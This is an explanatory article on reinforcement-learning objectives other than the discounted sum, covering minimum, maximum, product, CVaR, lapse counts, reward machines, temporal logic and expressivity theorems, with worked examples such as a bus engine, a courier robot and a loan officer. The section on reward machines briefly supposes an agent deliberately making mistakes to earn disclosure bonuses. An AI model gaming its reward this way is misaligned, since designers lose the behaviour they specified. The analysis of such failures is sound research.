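# Alternatives to the Discounted Sum for Agent Objectives: Minimum, Maximum, Product, Tail Risk and Thresholds

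## Step scores, runs, and ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program or a robot) learns by acting and receiving a number after each action. A high number means the action went well by the designer's standard. Because an agent takes many actions, the designer also needs a rule that combines the numbers into one overall score, so that different ways of behaving can be compared. The usual rule is a sum in which later numbers weigh a little less than earlier ones. A designer could instead take the lowest number, take the highest, multiply them all, or count how many fell below a threshold. These rules differ in what behavior they reward, how much computation they need, whether an agent that plans by them keeps to its plan, and how an agent can get a high overall score without doing what the designer wanted.

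### The decision process

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$. It receives a step score $r(s,a)$, which the literature calls a reward, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. A run, also called an episode, trajectory or rollout, is one complete sequence of states, actions and step scores. Because transitions can be random, one policy can produce many different runs.

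*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a process small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is either low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine scores 1, and the mileage becomes high with probability 1/2. Keeping a high-mileage engine scores 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine scores −0.5 in either state and always resets the mileage to low.

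To compare policies for this manager, the usual method multiplies each step score by a power of the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. For a run with step scores $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ the discounted sum is

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

The literature calls this figure the return. Its useful property is that the return from any step onward equals the score at that step plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step onward: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The same property carries over to the best average return that any policy can get from a state, written $V^*(s)$, and gives the Bellman equation:

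$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

A state's value is the immediate score of its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives the low-mileage state a value of 5.3448 and the high-mileage state 4.3103. In the high-mileage state, replacing the engine yields −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.3448 = 4.3103, while keeping it for one more period yields 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3103 = 4.0793, so the best policy is to replace it. Neither calculation uses the engine's past earnings, so a manager who maximises a discounted sum can ignore them.

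### What "additive" means, and why the sum became the default

The discounted sum is additive, so a step's contribution doesn't depend on how the other steps scored. Raising a step's score from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the total as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, whether the rest of the run went well or badly. A high score at one step can therefore make up for a low score at another.

The definition must also require that a step's amount depend only on what happens at that step. Otherwise every numerical valuation of whole runs would fit it, because, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, any such valuation becomes a sum if each step is credited with the change it makes to the valuation so far. Unlike an ordinary reward, such a step score generally depends on the entire history.

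Economists took the discounted sum from a model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Koopmans (1960) with the first axiomatic development of discounted additive utility. According to Rawat, Koopmans derived it from stationarity (preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates) and impatience (earlier rewards are preferred to equal later ones). Economists accordingly treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's tastes, while in reinforcement learning it is more often a setting that the engineer tunes.

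Engineers had computational reasons for using the discounted sum. Bellman (1957) calculated that a ten-stage decision with ten options per stage, treated as a single problem, takes $10^{10}$ evaluations, or 2.77 million hours at one per second. His equation breaks it into ten small problems. Blackwell (1965) then proved that each sweep of the equation over all the states multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps bring the error below one per cent of its starting value. He also proved that, with finitely many actions, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Discounting also keeps the total score of an endless run finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. These results show that the discounted sum is convenient, but they give little reason to think that it expresses what a designer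 wants.

The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, treating a goal as a set of preferences between runs and between lotteries over runs. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice ensure that each run can be given a number such that the preferred lottery is the one with the higher average. Splitting that number into step scores requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same first step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between their numbers by a factor $\gamma$, which may depend on that step but not on what follows it.

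Scoring a run by its lowest step score violates this axiom. Suppose the first step scores 0.4. Two futures whose lowest scores are 0.6 and 0.5 now tie, because the lowest score in either run is 0.4. Two futures whose lowest scores are 0.3 and 0.2 still differ by 0.1. The first pair requires a discount factor of 0 and the second a factor of 1, so no single factor fits both. Judging runs by their worst step is a definite goal, but no sum of ordinary step scores represents it across all possible runs. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* lists work from the 1970s by the economists Kreps, Jaquette and Porteus on sequential decisions without additive utility.

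### Two layers: steps within a run, and runs that differ by chance

An objective needs two operators. The first combines the step scores within a run into a result, $Z$. Because chance makes runs differ, the second combines the results of many runs into a single figure for the policy. The standard objective uses the discounted sum for the first and the mean for the second, so often that the choice of the mean goes unnoticed. Recursive utility functions in economics make both choices explicit, with a "time aggregator" and a "risk aggregator".

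| What it combines | Operator | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a run | Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ |
| Steps within a run | Discounted sum | $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ |
| Steps within a run | Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ |
| Steps within a run | Maximum | $\max_t r_t$ |
| Steps within a run | Product | $\prod_t r_t$ |
| Steps within a run | Count of lapses | $N_c$ = number of steps with $r_t < c$ |
| Steps within a run | Threshold on every step | pass if $N_c = 0$ |
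| Steps within a run | Budget of lapses | pass if $N_c \le k$ |
| Runs that differ by chance | Mean | $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ |
| Runs that differ by chance | CVaR | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$ |
| Runs that differ by chance | Probability of passing | $\Pr(Z \ge z)$ |

A lapse is a step whose score falls below the stated standard $c$. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Its formula uses the quantile $q_u(Z)$, which is the result that separates the worst fraction $u$ of runs from the rest.

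*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective as $\mathbb{E}[f(r_0, \dots, r_{T-1})]$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $f$ may be any function of the run's scores, such as the maximum, minimum or product. This objective allows any way of combining scores within a run but always averages the results across runs. An agent can optimise many of these functions with standard methods if it keeps a short summary of its past scores.

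"Worst case" and "variance" can each refer to steps within a run or to a policy's different runs. The worst case may be the worst step of a run, which the minimum measures, or the worst runs of a policy, which CVaR measures. A policy that scores 0.9 at every step in half its runs and 0.1 at every step in the other half has no variance within any run but high variance between runs. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft under the discounted sum minus the variance of the scores within the run. A safe landing and a crash each produce one very large score, positive or negative, which makes the variance large, so the agent stayed in the air until the mission ended. A penalty on variance between runs would not necessarily have had that effect, because a policy that lands safely every time could do well under it.

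The order of averaging over runs and combining step scores matters too. Suppose a run scores 0.5 at the first step and then either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Its lowest score is either 0.5 or 0.1, which averages to 0.3. Averaging the second step first gives 0.5, so the minimum of the two steps is then 0.5. For the maximum, the two orders give 0.7 and 0.5. For the sum, both orders give 1, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

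The Bellman equation relies on this fact because it averages over next states at every step, before it has finished adding. Replacing its plus sign with a minimum or maximum changes the objective. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2006 method by Quah and Quek for maximising the highest discounted score swapped the two operations, and in effect optimised the maximum of the average scores instead of the average maximum. A nested risk measure interleaves the operations on purpose, applying a measure such as CVaR to the next step's risk value at each step instead of once to the final result.

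### Four runs compared

Suppose a courier robot makes four deliveries and an inspector scores each between 0 and 1. Here are four possible runs, with the highest figure in each column in bold.

| Run | Step scores | Sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Minimum | Maximum | Product | Lapses below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.3 | **3.15** | **2.79** | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2572 | 1 |
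| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.06 | **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.1296 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.2916** | 1 |
| D | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.18 | 0.45 | **1.0** | 0.1125 | 1 |

Each of the four runs ranks first under at least one operator. A has the highest sum, although its last delivery was the worst of all sixteen. B has the lowest sum but the highest minimum, and it is the only run to pass the test "every step at least 0.5". D has the highest maximum because one of its deliveries was perfect, and its other three don't affect the maximum.

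A and C are nearly the same run, but the product ranks C above A, reversing the order given by the sum. C scores 0.05 lower than A on each of three deliveries and 0.1 higher on the fourth, so its sum is 0.05 lower. The product depends on proportional differences. C's fourth score is a third higher and its other three are about 5 per cent lower, so its product is 13 per cent higher.

A and D have the same number of lapses, though A missed the standard by 0.2 and D by only 0.05.

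Of these operators, only the discounted sum depends on when each score occurs. A's bad delivery comes last, where it is discounted most. Moving it to the front lowers A's discounted sum to 2.62, below C's 2.73, and leaves every other figure in A's row unchanged. The other operators can also be discounted. Tang and colleagues define a discounted minimum as the lowest of $r_0, \gamma r_1, \gamma^2 r_2$ and so on. When scores are positive, this minimum can be lower than any score in the run. Run B gets 0.6 × 0.9³ = 0.437, for example, because its fourth delivery comes late.

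The choice of operator also affects how learning agents behave. Tang and colleagues trained an agent to cross a three-by-four grid, with a small penalty that varied from cell to cell and a positive score at the goal. They changed only the operator that combined the step scores. Under the discounted maximum, the penalties along the way no longer mattered and the agent favoured short paths. It learned to act more cautiously under the discounted minimum.

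Suppose policy X produces run A with probability 0.8 and run B otherwise, while policy Y always produces run D.

| Objective | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the sum | **3.00** | 2.45 |
| CVaR of the sum, worst fifth of runs | 2.40 | **2.45** |
| Mean of the minimum | 0.36 | **0.45** |
| CVaR of the minimum, worst fifth of runs | 0.30 | **0.45** |
| Probability that the minimum is at least 0.5 | **0.2** | 0 |

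Changing either operator can change which policy is better. With the sum inside each run, X is better on the mean but slightly worse on CVaR. With the minimum inside each run, Y is better on the mean, but X is more likely to pass, since D never meets the standard and B always does. The operator inside the run also determines which runs count as the worst. Policy X's worst fifth consists of its B runs under the sum, but entirely of A runs under the minimum, which ranks the B runs best.

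## Norms about a whole course of conduct, and how many a discounted sum can state

People often judge conduct over a whole run, or over many runs, by standards such as "never", "at least once" and "no more than three times". Such a standard is called a conduct norm. The eight norms below are tests for the operators.

| Norm | Everyday example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Never do X | A pharmacist never sells a prescription drug without a prescription | No step contains X |
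| Never fall below a standard | A nurse keeps a vaccine refrigerator cold enough all day | $\min_t r_t \ge c$ |
| Do X at least once | A school holds a fire drill at least once a term | Some step contains X |
| At most $k$ lapses | A driver commits no more than three speeding offences | $N_c \le k$ |
| Rarely end in catastrophe | A ferry company loses a ship on fewer than two crossings in a million | $\Pr(\text{catastrophe}) < \delta$ |
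| Treat like cases evenly | A loan officer gives the same answer to two applicants with the same finances | Like cases get like decisions |
| Disclose and repair after a lapse | An accountant who finds her own mistake tells the client, then corrects it | After each lapse come a disclosure and then a repair |
| Keep a way back open | A hiker avoids climbing down a ledge that she couldn't climb back up | The agent can reach the start from every state it visits |

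An inspector with a full record of one run could check most of these norms. She couldn't check "rarely end in catastrophe", because one safe crossing is weak evidence about the chance of disaster. She also couldn't check "keep a way back open" from a record of the hiker's steps alone, because it depends on what the hiker could have done.

### What penalties and bonuses achieve

A designer who has only a discounted sum can try to state a ban on X by penalizing it, but discounting shrinks the penalty if X happens late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty at step 500 counts for only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.66$ per cent of its undiscounted value.

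This matters most when the gains come before the harm. Suppose a haulage firm saves 1 a day by skipping brake inspections, and its brakes fail after 460 days, which brings a penalty of 10,000 and ends the run. At the start, the discounted savings are worth 99.0 and the discounted penalty is 98.2. If inspecting scores 0 every day, skipping inspections has the higher total. Raising the penalty to a million moves the break-even point to day 917. Without discounting, the savings would take a million days to cover that penalty.

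Penalties work better if they arrive at the same step as X. If ordinary steps score between 0 and 1, everything from that step onward is worth at most 100, so a penalty above 100 makes X worse than any alternative that avoids it.

Often the agent can't be certain of avoiding X. Suppose a car journey is worth 1 and injures someone with probability 1 in 100,000. If the penalty for an injury is 50,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the car makes the journey. If it is a million, the expected penalty is 10 and the car never makes the journey. Any finite penalty implies that some number of journeys is worth one injury, which an absolute ban rules out.

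Absolute bans break continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a forbidden act, no gamble with any chance of C is as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward fits such preferences and the agent needs two, in strict order of priority. The agent compares policies on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. The paper also shows that the best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies. But under strict priority, a policy with a one-in-a-trillion smaller chance of injury would beat a far more useful one, so the car would again stay in the garage.

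A discounted sum can't state norms that involve counting, for a different reason. Suppose each speeding offence saves the driver $g$ and incurs a penalty $d$. Every offence raises the total if $g$ is larger than $d$ and lowers it if $d$ is larger. The best policy is therefore to speed always or never, and no value of $d$ makes three offences worthwhile but not a fourth. Bonuses have the same defect. If the bonus for a fire drill is more than the school's cost of running it, the tenth drill is as profitable as the first.

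Even treatment fails by simple algebra. The loan officer has four possible policies for her two applicants: yes to both, no to both, or yes to only one of them. Suppose each decision gets a step score that depends only on the applicant and the answer. Then

$$V(\text{yes, yes}) + V(\text{no, no}) = V(\text{yes, no}) + V(\text{no, yes}),$$

because each side contains the same four scores. The two even policies can't both score higher than the two uneven ones, with or without discounting.

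### Inducing the best policy and ranking all policies

How serious these failures are depends on what it means for step scores to express a norm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two meanings. In the weaker sense, the scores express a norm if the desired policy is optimal under them. Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some ordinary step score, one that depends only on the current step (a Markov reward), because the designer can score 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for every other. But to write down those scores, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

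The stronger test requires the scores to rank all policies in the same order as the norm. Skalse and Abate prefer this test because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and the policy it does find depends on how the scores rank imperfect ones. The discounted sum fails this test far more often than the weaker one.

Before them, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways for a designer to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each kind, they proved that there is an environment and a task for which no ordinary step score works. In the main version of the test for a set of acceptable policies, all of those policies must be optimal and every other policy must score lower. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those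 that choose a different action in each state. In the loan officer's case, the acceptable policies are the even ones, which choose the same action in both states. She can still learn one of them, for instance if approvals score higher than refusals, but no step scores make both even policies, and only those, optimal.

A looser test lets acceptable policies differ in score as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose the loan officer's only unacceptable policy is to refuse both applicants. If the other three policies tie for best, the equation above implies that refusing both ties with them. If their scores may differ, scoring approvals above refusals is enough. Abel and colleagues give a case with this structure and polynomial-time algorithms that find suitable step scores or show that none exist.

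Their theorem shows that failures exist but not how common they are. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates it as if every finite environment had such a task, but an environment with a single state doesn't, because step scores there can pick out any action or set of actions.

Another of the 2021 counterexamples requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that policies which differ only in that state produce identical runs, so a preference between them isn't a preference about outcomes. That reply doesn't apply to the loan officer, whose policies produce different runs. Bowling and colleagues trace cases like hers to a violation of the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, which the minimum over time also violates.

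Using several rewards, each with its own lower limit, removes some of these obstacles. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of such rewards and limits picks out exactly that set. For the loan officer, one reward could be approvals for the first applicant minus approvals for the second, and another could be the reverse. If she must keep both at zero or above, the two even policies are the only deterministic ones that pass. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an officer who tosses a separate coin for each applicant also averages zero on both rewards, yet treats the two differently half the time.

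### Several objectives, and caution about risk

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem about the ranking of all policies when an agent has several rewards. A home-help robot might have separate step scores for safety, speed and tidiness, so that each policy has three expected discounted sums, $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$. The designer chooses a rule that ranks policies by these figures. A single ordinary step score can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum, $w_1J_1 + w_2J_2 + w_3J_3$. Four natural rules fail:

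- MaxMin ranks policies by the lowest of their figures.
- MaxSat counts how many figures reach their thresholds.
- ConSat maximises one figure, provided that another reaches its threshold.
- LexMax compares policies on the most important figure and uses the next one only to break ties.

The proof relies on an expected discounted sum being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. The step scores are the weights, and the sum stays linear whatever weights a designer chooses. A weighted sum therefore cannot reproduce how MaxMin ranks three policies with the figures (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). MaxMin ranks the third policy first and ties the other two. A weighted sum that ties those two must weight both figures equally, and then the third ties with them.

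The exceptions are cases in which the rule makes no difference. For example, MaxMin reduces to a single reward if the same reward has the lowest expected sum under every policy. MaxMin takes its minimum over the expected sums of different rewards, so the theorem doesn't directly concern the lowest step score in a run.

Another theorem by Skalse and Abate limits the attitudes to risk that a discounted sum can express. Suppose a designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the return before averaging. With the square root, the certain return is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. The theorem shows that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, the designer can't rewrite the step scores so that their discounted sum equals the square root of the old one. If two sets of step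 scores rank every conceivable run in the same order, one discounted sum must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, and such a change leaves the attitude to risk as it was. Exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions are ruled out for the same reason. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the current state may not contain that information.

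Even a weighted sum fails when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play scores 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work scores 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

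| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But each day the agent faces the same four values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The general theorem concerns preferences between policies. Its conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency and Pareto indifference, which requires the combined preference to rank two options equally whenever every component preference does. If the components may have different discount factors, no combined preference that ignores the past can satisfy all these conditions, because its discount factor would have to equal each component's. A household robot would face this problem if it served two people with different degrees of patience, or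 if it had both a short-term and a long-term goal. Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the agent keep some memory of the past, which adds one parameter for each objective.

### The case for the sum

The best defence of additive scoring comes from axioms. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Pitis, adds three axioms to the classical four. The agent must be indifferent between policies that produce identical futures, its plans for the next step must agree with its preferences when that step arrives, and the distant future must eventually stop mattering. Together, the seven imply that the value of a plan is an immediate score plus a discounted value of what follows, much as in the Bellman equation.

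The seven axioms don't imply a fixed discount factor. The paper's example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but can't climb up. Walking forever on the high, middle or low path is worth 50, 0 or 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step scores that fit the walker's best plans give the high path a lower value than the middle one, and no other fixed factor fits the example either. The valuations still satisfy all seven axioms, but the factor has to vary with the state and action, and it may exceed 1 at some steps. The axioms therefore support a more general additive rule than the usual discounted sum.

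Anyone who holds a norm that no additive rule can express must reject at least one of the axioms, and it's fair to ask whether the norm or the axiom is wrong. For example, a limit on the chance of catastrophe can violate the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers A to B to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of C.

Suppose the ferry company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its risk below two sinkings per million crossings. The safe route earns 1 at a risk of one per million, and the fast route earns 3 at a risk of three per million, so the company chooses the safe route. If a coin toss keeps the ship in port half the time, the safe route earns 0.5 on average at a risk of 0.5 per million, and the fast route earns 1.5 at a risk of 1.5 per million. Both now meet the limit, so the company switches to the fast route. Bowling and colleagues construct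 reversals of this kind for agents that maximise one expected sum under a constraint on another.

A defender of the sum can answer that the reversal counts against the norm. Passengers who sail on the fast route still face a risk of three per million, and the days in port don't protect them. That is a good objection to limits on an average over days, but many regulators and engineers set limits on average risk, and the discounted sum can't represent those limits. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar argument about biological drives. Changes in the relative weight of several drives can be included in the state, but a drive that acts as a minimum requirement is hard to convert into a single reward.

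### What a richer state can and can't add

Defenders of the sum also reply that many of the failures arise because the state omits something about the past, such as the number of offences or the lowest score so far. If the state includes that information, an ordinary step score can depend on it. The fourth speeding offence can carry a penalty that the first three don't, and the second loan decision can lose points if it differs from the first. If the state includes the entire history, a sum can represent any numerical valuation of runs.

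The reply is correct, but the sum no longer expresses the norm. The designer could score every step 0 except the last, and score the last step 1 if the run met the norm. Adding these scores is trivial. The designer has to write the norm into the rule that updates the memory and the test at the end.

The memory required can also become very large. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis builds a suitable state by grouping histories after which the agent would have the same preferences. There may be uncountably many groups even when the environment has finitely many states. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a score that depends on the whole history.

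Skalse and Abate consider a tree-shaped environment, in which the current state reveals the whole path to it. Their restriction on attitudes to risk does not apply there, and step scores can reproduce any transformation of the original sum. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to choose these scores, and the scores would no longer induce the same conduct in a different environment.

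A discounted sum can't express a limit on probability, even with perfect memory of the run. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. One method assigns any number to each run and ranks policies by their average, which is as much as a sum with perfect memory can do. The paper proves that this method can't express the aim of making some run happen with at least a given probability while being indifferent to any further increase. If that run gets a higher number than the others, each further increase in its probability raises the average. In the ferry company's case, a penalty for sinking would still reward extra safety after the risk had fallen below the limit, which a designer may welcome but which is a different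 norm from the limit itself.

### Order, disclosure and repair

The plain sum, minimum, maximum, product and count of lapses are symmetric operators, meaning that they ignore the order of the step scores. None of them can therefore express the norm "disclose and repair after a lapse". Suppose an accountant's mistake scores 0.2, her disclosure 0.6 and her correction 0.9. Reversing the order of these scores leaves the minimum, product and sum unchanged. The discounted sum depends on order, but only because it weights each score by its distance from the start. It has no term for whether a disclosure followed a particular mistake.

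These norms also need a record of events, because the scores leave out what happened. A score of 0.6 could come from a disclosure or from mediocre work on another task. A symmetric operator such as the variance can measure whether a loan officer's scores are uniform, but it can't identify which applicants were alike.

Linear temporal logic is one language for stating them. Its formulas combine statements about single steps with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and with four temporal operators: next (○), always (□), eventually (◇) and until. Each formula is true or false of a whole run, and a policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true. "Never do X" becomes □¬X, and "do X at least once" becomes ◇X. The accountant's norm becomes

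$$\Box\big(\text{lapse} \rightarrow \Diamond(\text{disclosure} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{repair})\big).$$

In words, whenever a lapse occurs, a disclosure eventually follows, and a repair eventually follows the disclosure. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an accountant can wait 20 years and still satisfy the formula. Adding a deadline requires the operator "next" (○). For example, "○disclosure or ○○disclosure" allows up to two steps for the disclosure.

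A reward machine sets the score for each step using a small memory of past events. It consists of a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them, and a scoring rule for each move. Three states are enough for the accountant: clear, undisclosed and unrepaired. A lapse moves the machine from clear to undisclosed, a disclosure moves it to unrepaired, and a repair returns it to clear. If the machine deducts 2 points for each step in the undisclosed state and 1 for each step in the unrepaired state, prompt disclosure and prompt repair both reduce the total deduction. Correcting the lapse without disclosing it leaves the machine in the undisclosed state, so the deductions continue.

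The details of such a machine affect how an agent can game it. If a lapse subtracted 0.5 from the reward and a disclosure added 1, an agent could make mistakes to disclose them and gain 0.5 each time. Penalizing delay avoids this. The machine still depends on what the designer labels as a disclosure, so a footnote nobody reads might count. With only three memory states, it also can't record a second lapse while the first is outstanding. Researchers have built more flexible versions, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses one in which moves between memory states can be random.

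Subramani and colleagues show that reward machines and logical formulas cannot replace each other. A reward machine's total changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, whereas a formula's score can jump. Suppose a policy does X with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step of an endless run. It will almost surely do X at some point, so its probability of satisfying □¬X is 0, while a policy that never does X has a probability of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for each X, the expected totals are −0.1 and 0. The formula captures "never" exactly, but a learning agent would get little guidance from it, because a policy that does X once in a million steps scores the same as one that does X constantly. Over a run of only 1,000 steps, the contrast is less extreme, because the first policy has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding X.

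Formulas have the opposite weakness. They can't grade quality, because each run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. In a deterministic environment, no formula can put three deterministic policies in strict order. It can separate accountants who repair their mistakes from those who don't, but it can't also rank fast repairs above slow ones. The long-run average score, another option in the comparison, ignores any finite stretch of a run, so a disaster in the first week has no effect if later conduct is normal. Subramani and colleagues found methods that can express everything the others can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise those methods efficiently in general.

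### Keeping a way back open

The hiker's norm depends on facts that no record of her run contains. Suppose two hikers take the same steps down and back up the same slope. One had a rope at every ledge, while the other would have been stranded if the weather had changed. Their records could still contain identical states, actions and scores. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Linear temporal logic can't express them because its formulas describe only what occurs in a run. Computation tree logic, a related language that describes branching possibilities, can express many of them.

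Skalse and Abate state modal tasks by letting the step score depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. An agent might score 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start. They prove that in any single known environment, some ordinary step score ranks all policies the same way as the modal one. But no single ordinary step score does so in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference.

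For a fixed, well-mapped mountain, a designer could list every ledge with no way back and attach a penalty to each, but the list would be long and useless on another mountain. Skalse and Abate regard this as a serious limitation because the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has fully described. They also argue that modal norms are useful when an agent trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where some dangers may be closer than they were in the simulator. A rule against entering states from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable leaves some margin for such errors, which a rule against entering only the unsafe states does not.

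## Computing a non-additive objective one step at a time

The discounted sum takes little compute to optimise because the Bellman equation works one step at a time. Many other operators have a similar step-by-step form, so agents can often optimise them with much the same algorithms. The main extra requirement is memory, because under most of these operators the best action can depend on past scores. Methods that ignore those scores can choose the wrong action.

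### Operators as folds

In programming, a fold is a calculation that goes through a list one item at a time and updates a running result. Tang and colleagues describe an operator as a fold with three parts: an initial value, an update rule that combines one score with the result so far, and a final step that turns the result into a single number. Their folds start at the end of the run and work back to the beginning.

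For the minimum, the initial value is +∞ and the update rule keeps the smaller of the new score and the result so far. Some operators need several running numbers. The mean needs a count and a total, and the variance also needs the total of the squared scores.

| Operator | Initial value | Update for a score $r$ | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $s = 0$ | $s \leftarrow r + \gamma s$ | none |
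| Minimum | $m = +\infty$ | $m \leftarrow \min(r, m)$ | none |
| Maximum | $m = -\infty$ | $m \leftarrow \max(r, m)$ | none |
| Product | $p = 1$ | $p \leftarrow rp$ | none |
| Mean | $n = 0,\ s = 0$ | $n \leftarrow n+1,\ s \leftarrow s + r$ | $s/n$ |
| Variance | $n = 0,\ s = 0,\ q = 0$ | as for the mean, and $q \leftarrow q + r^2$ | $q/n - (s/n)^2$ |

The courier robot's run C has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. To compute the variance, we work backwards from the last score, updating the count, sum and sum of squares from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.4, 0.16), (2, 1.3, 0.97), (3, 2.2, 1.78) and finally (4, 3.1, 2.59). The variance is 2.59/4 − (3.1/4)² = 0.047.

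The median doesn't fit this scheme. After scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, but the median after more scores depends on all three. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed number of running figures is enough to compute it for runs of every length.

Every fold has its own version of the Bellman equation. Write $\tau_\pi(s)$ for the running numbers that the fold produces from state $s$ to the end of the run under policy $\pi$, and write $\triangleright$ for the update rule. If nothing is left to chance, then

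$$\tau_\pi(s) = r \triangleright \tau_\pi(s'),$$

where $r$ is the score at $s$ and $s'$ is the next state. At the end of the run, $\tau_\pi$ equals the initial value. With the update rule for the discounted sum, this is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy. Tang and colleagues put the new update rule into three standard learning algorithms, Q-learning, PPO and TD3, and kept the rest of each algorithm largely as it was.

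### When the equation has one solution

If a run ends, the agent can solve the equation backwards from the last step. An endless run has no last step, so algorithms start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly. Tang and colleagues prove that only one solution exists if the update rule is contractive. This means that there is a number $k$ below 1 such that, for every score $r$ and any two results $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

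$$d(r \triangleright \tau_1,\ r \triangleright \tau_2) \le k\, d(\tau_1, \tau_2),$$

where $d$ measures distance. Adding a score must always bring two different guesses closer together. The discounted sum passes with $k = \gamma$, which is also why Blackwell's sweeps converge.

Computing the plain minimum one step at a time can give the wrong answer, because the equation for the value can have more than one solution. Suppose a machine stays in one state forever and scores 0.7 at every step. Its minimum score is 0.7, but the equation for its value is $v = \min(0.7, v)$, and every number up to 0.7 solves it. An algorithm that starts from a guess of 0 stays at 0.

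Discounting the minimum makes the solution unique, but it gives every endless run whose scores are all positive and bounded a value of 0. For example, the machine's discounted scores, $0.7\gamma^t$, shrink towards 0, so its value is 0. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one such run to another.

### When the best continuation depends on the past

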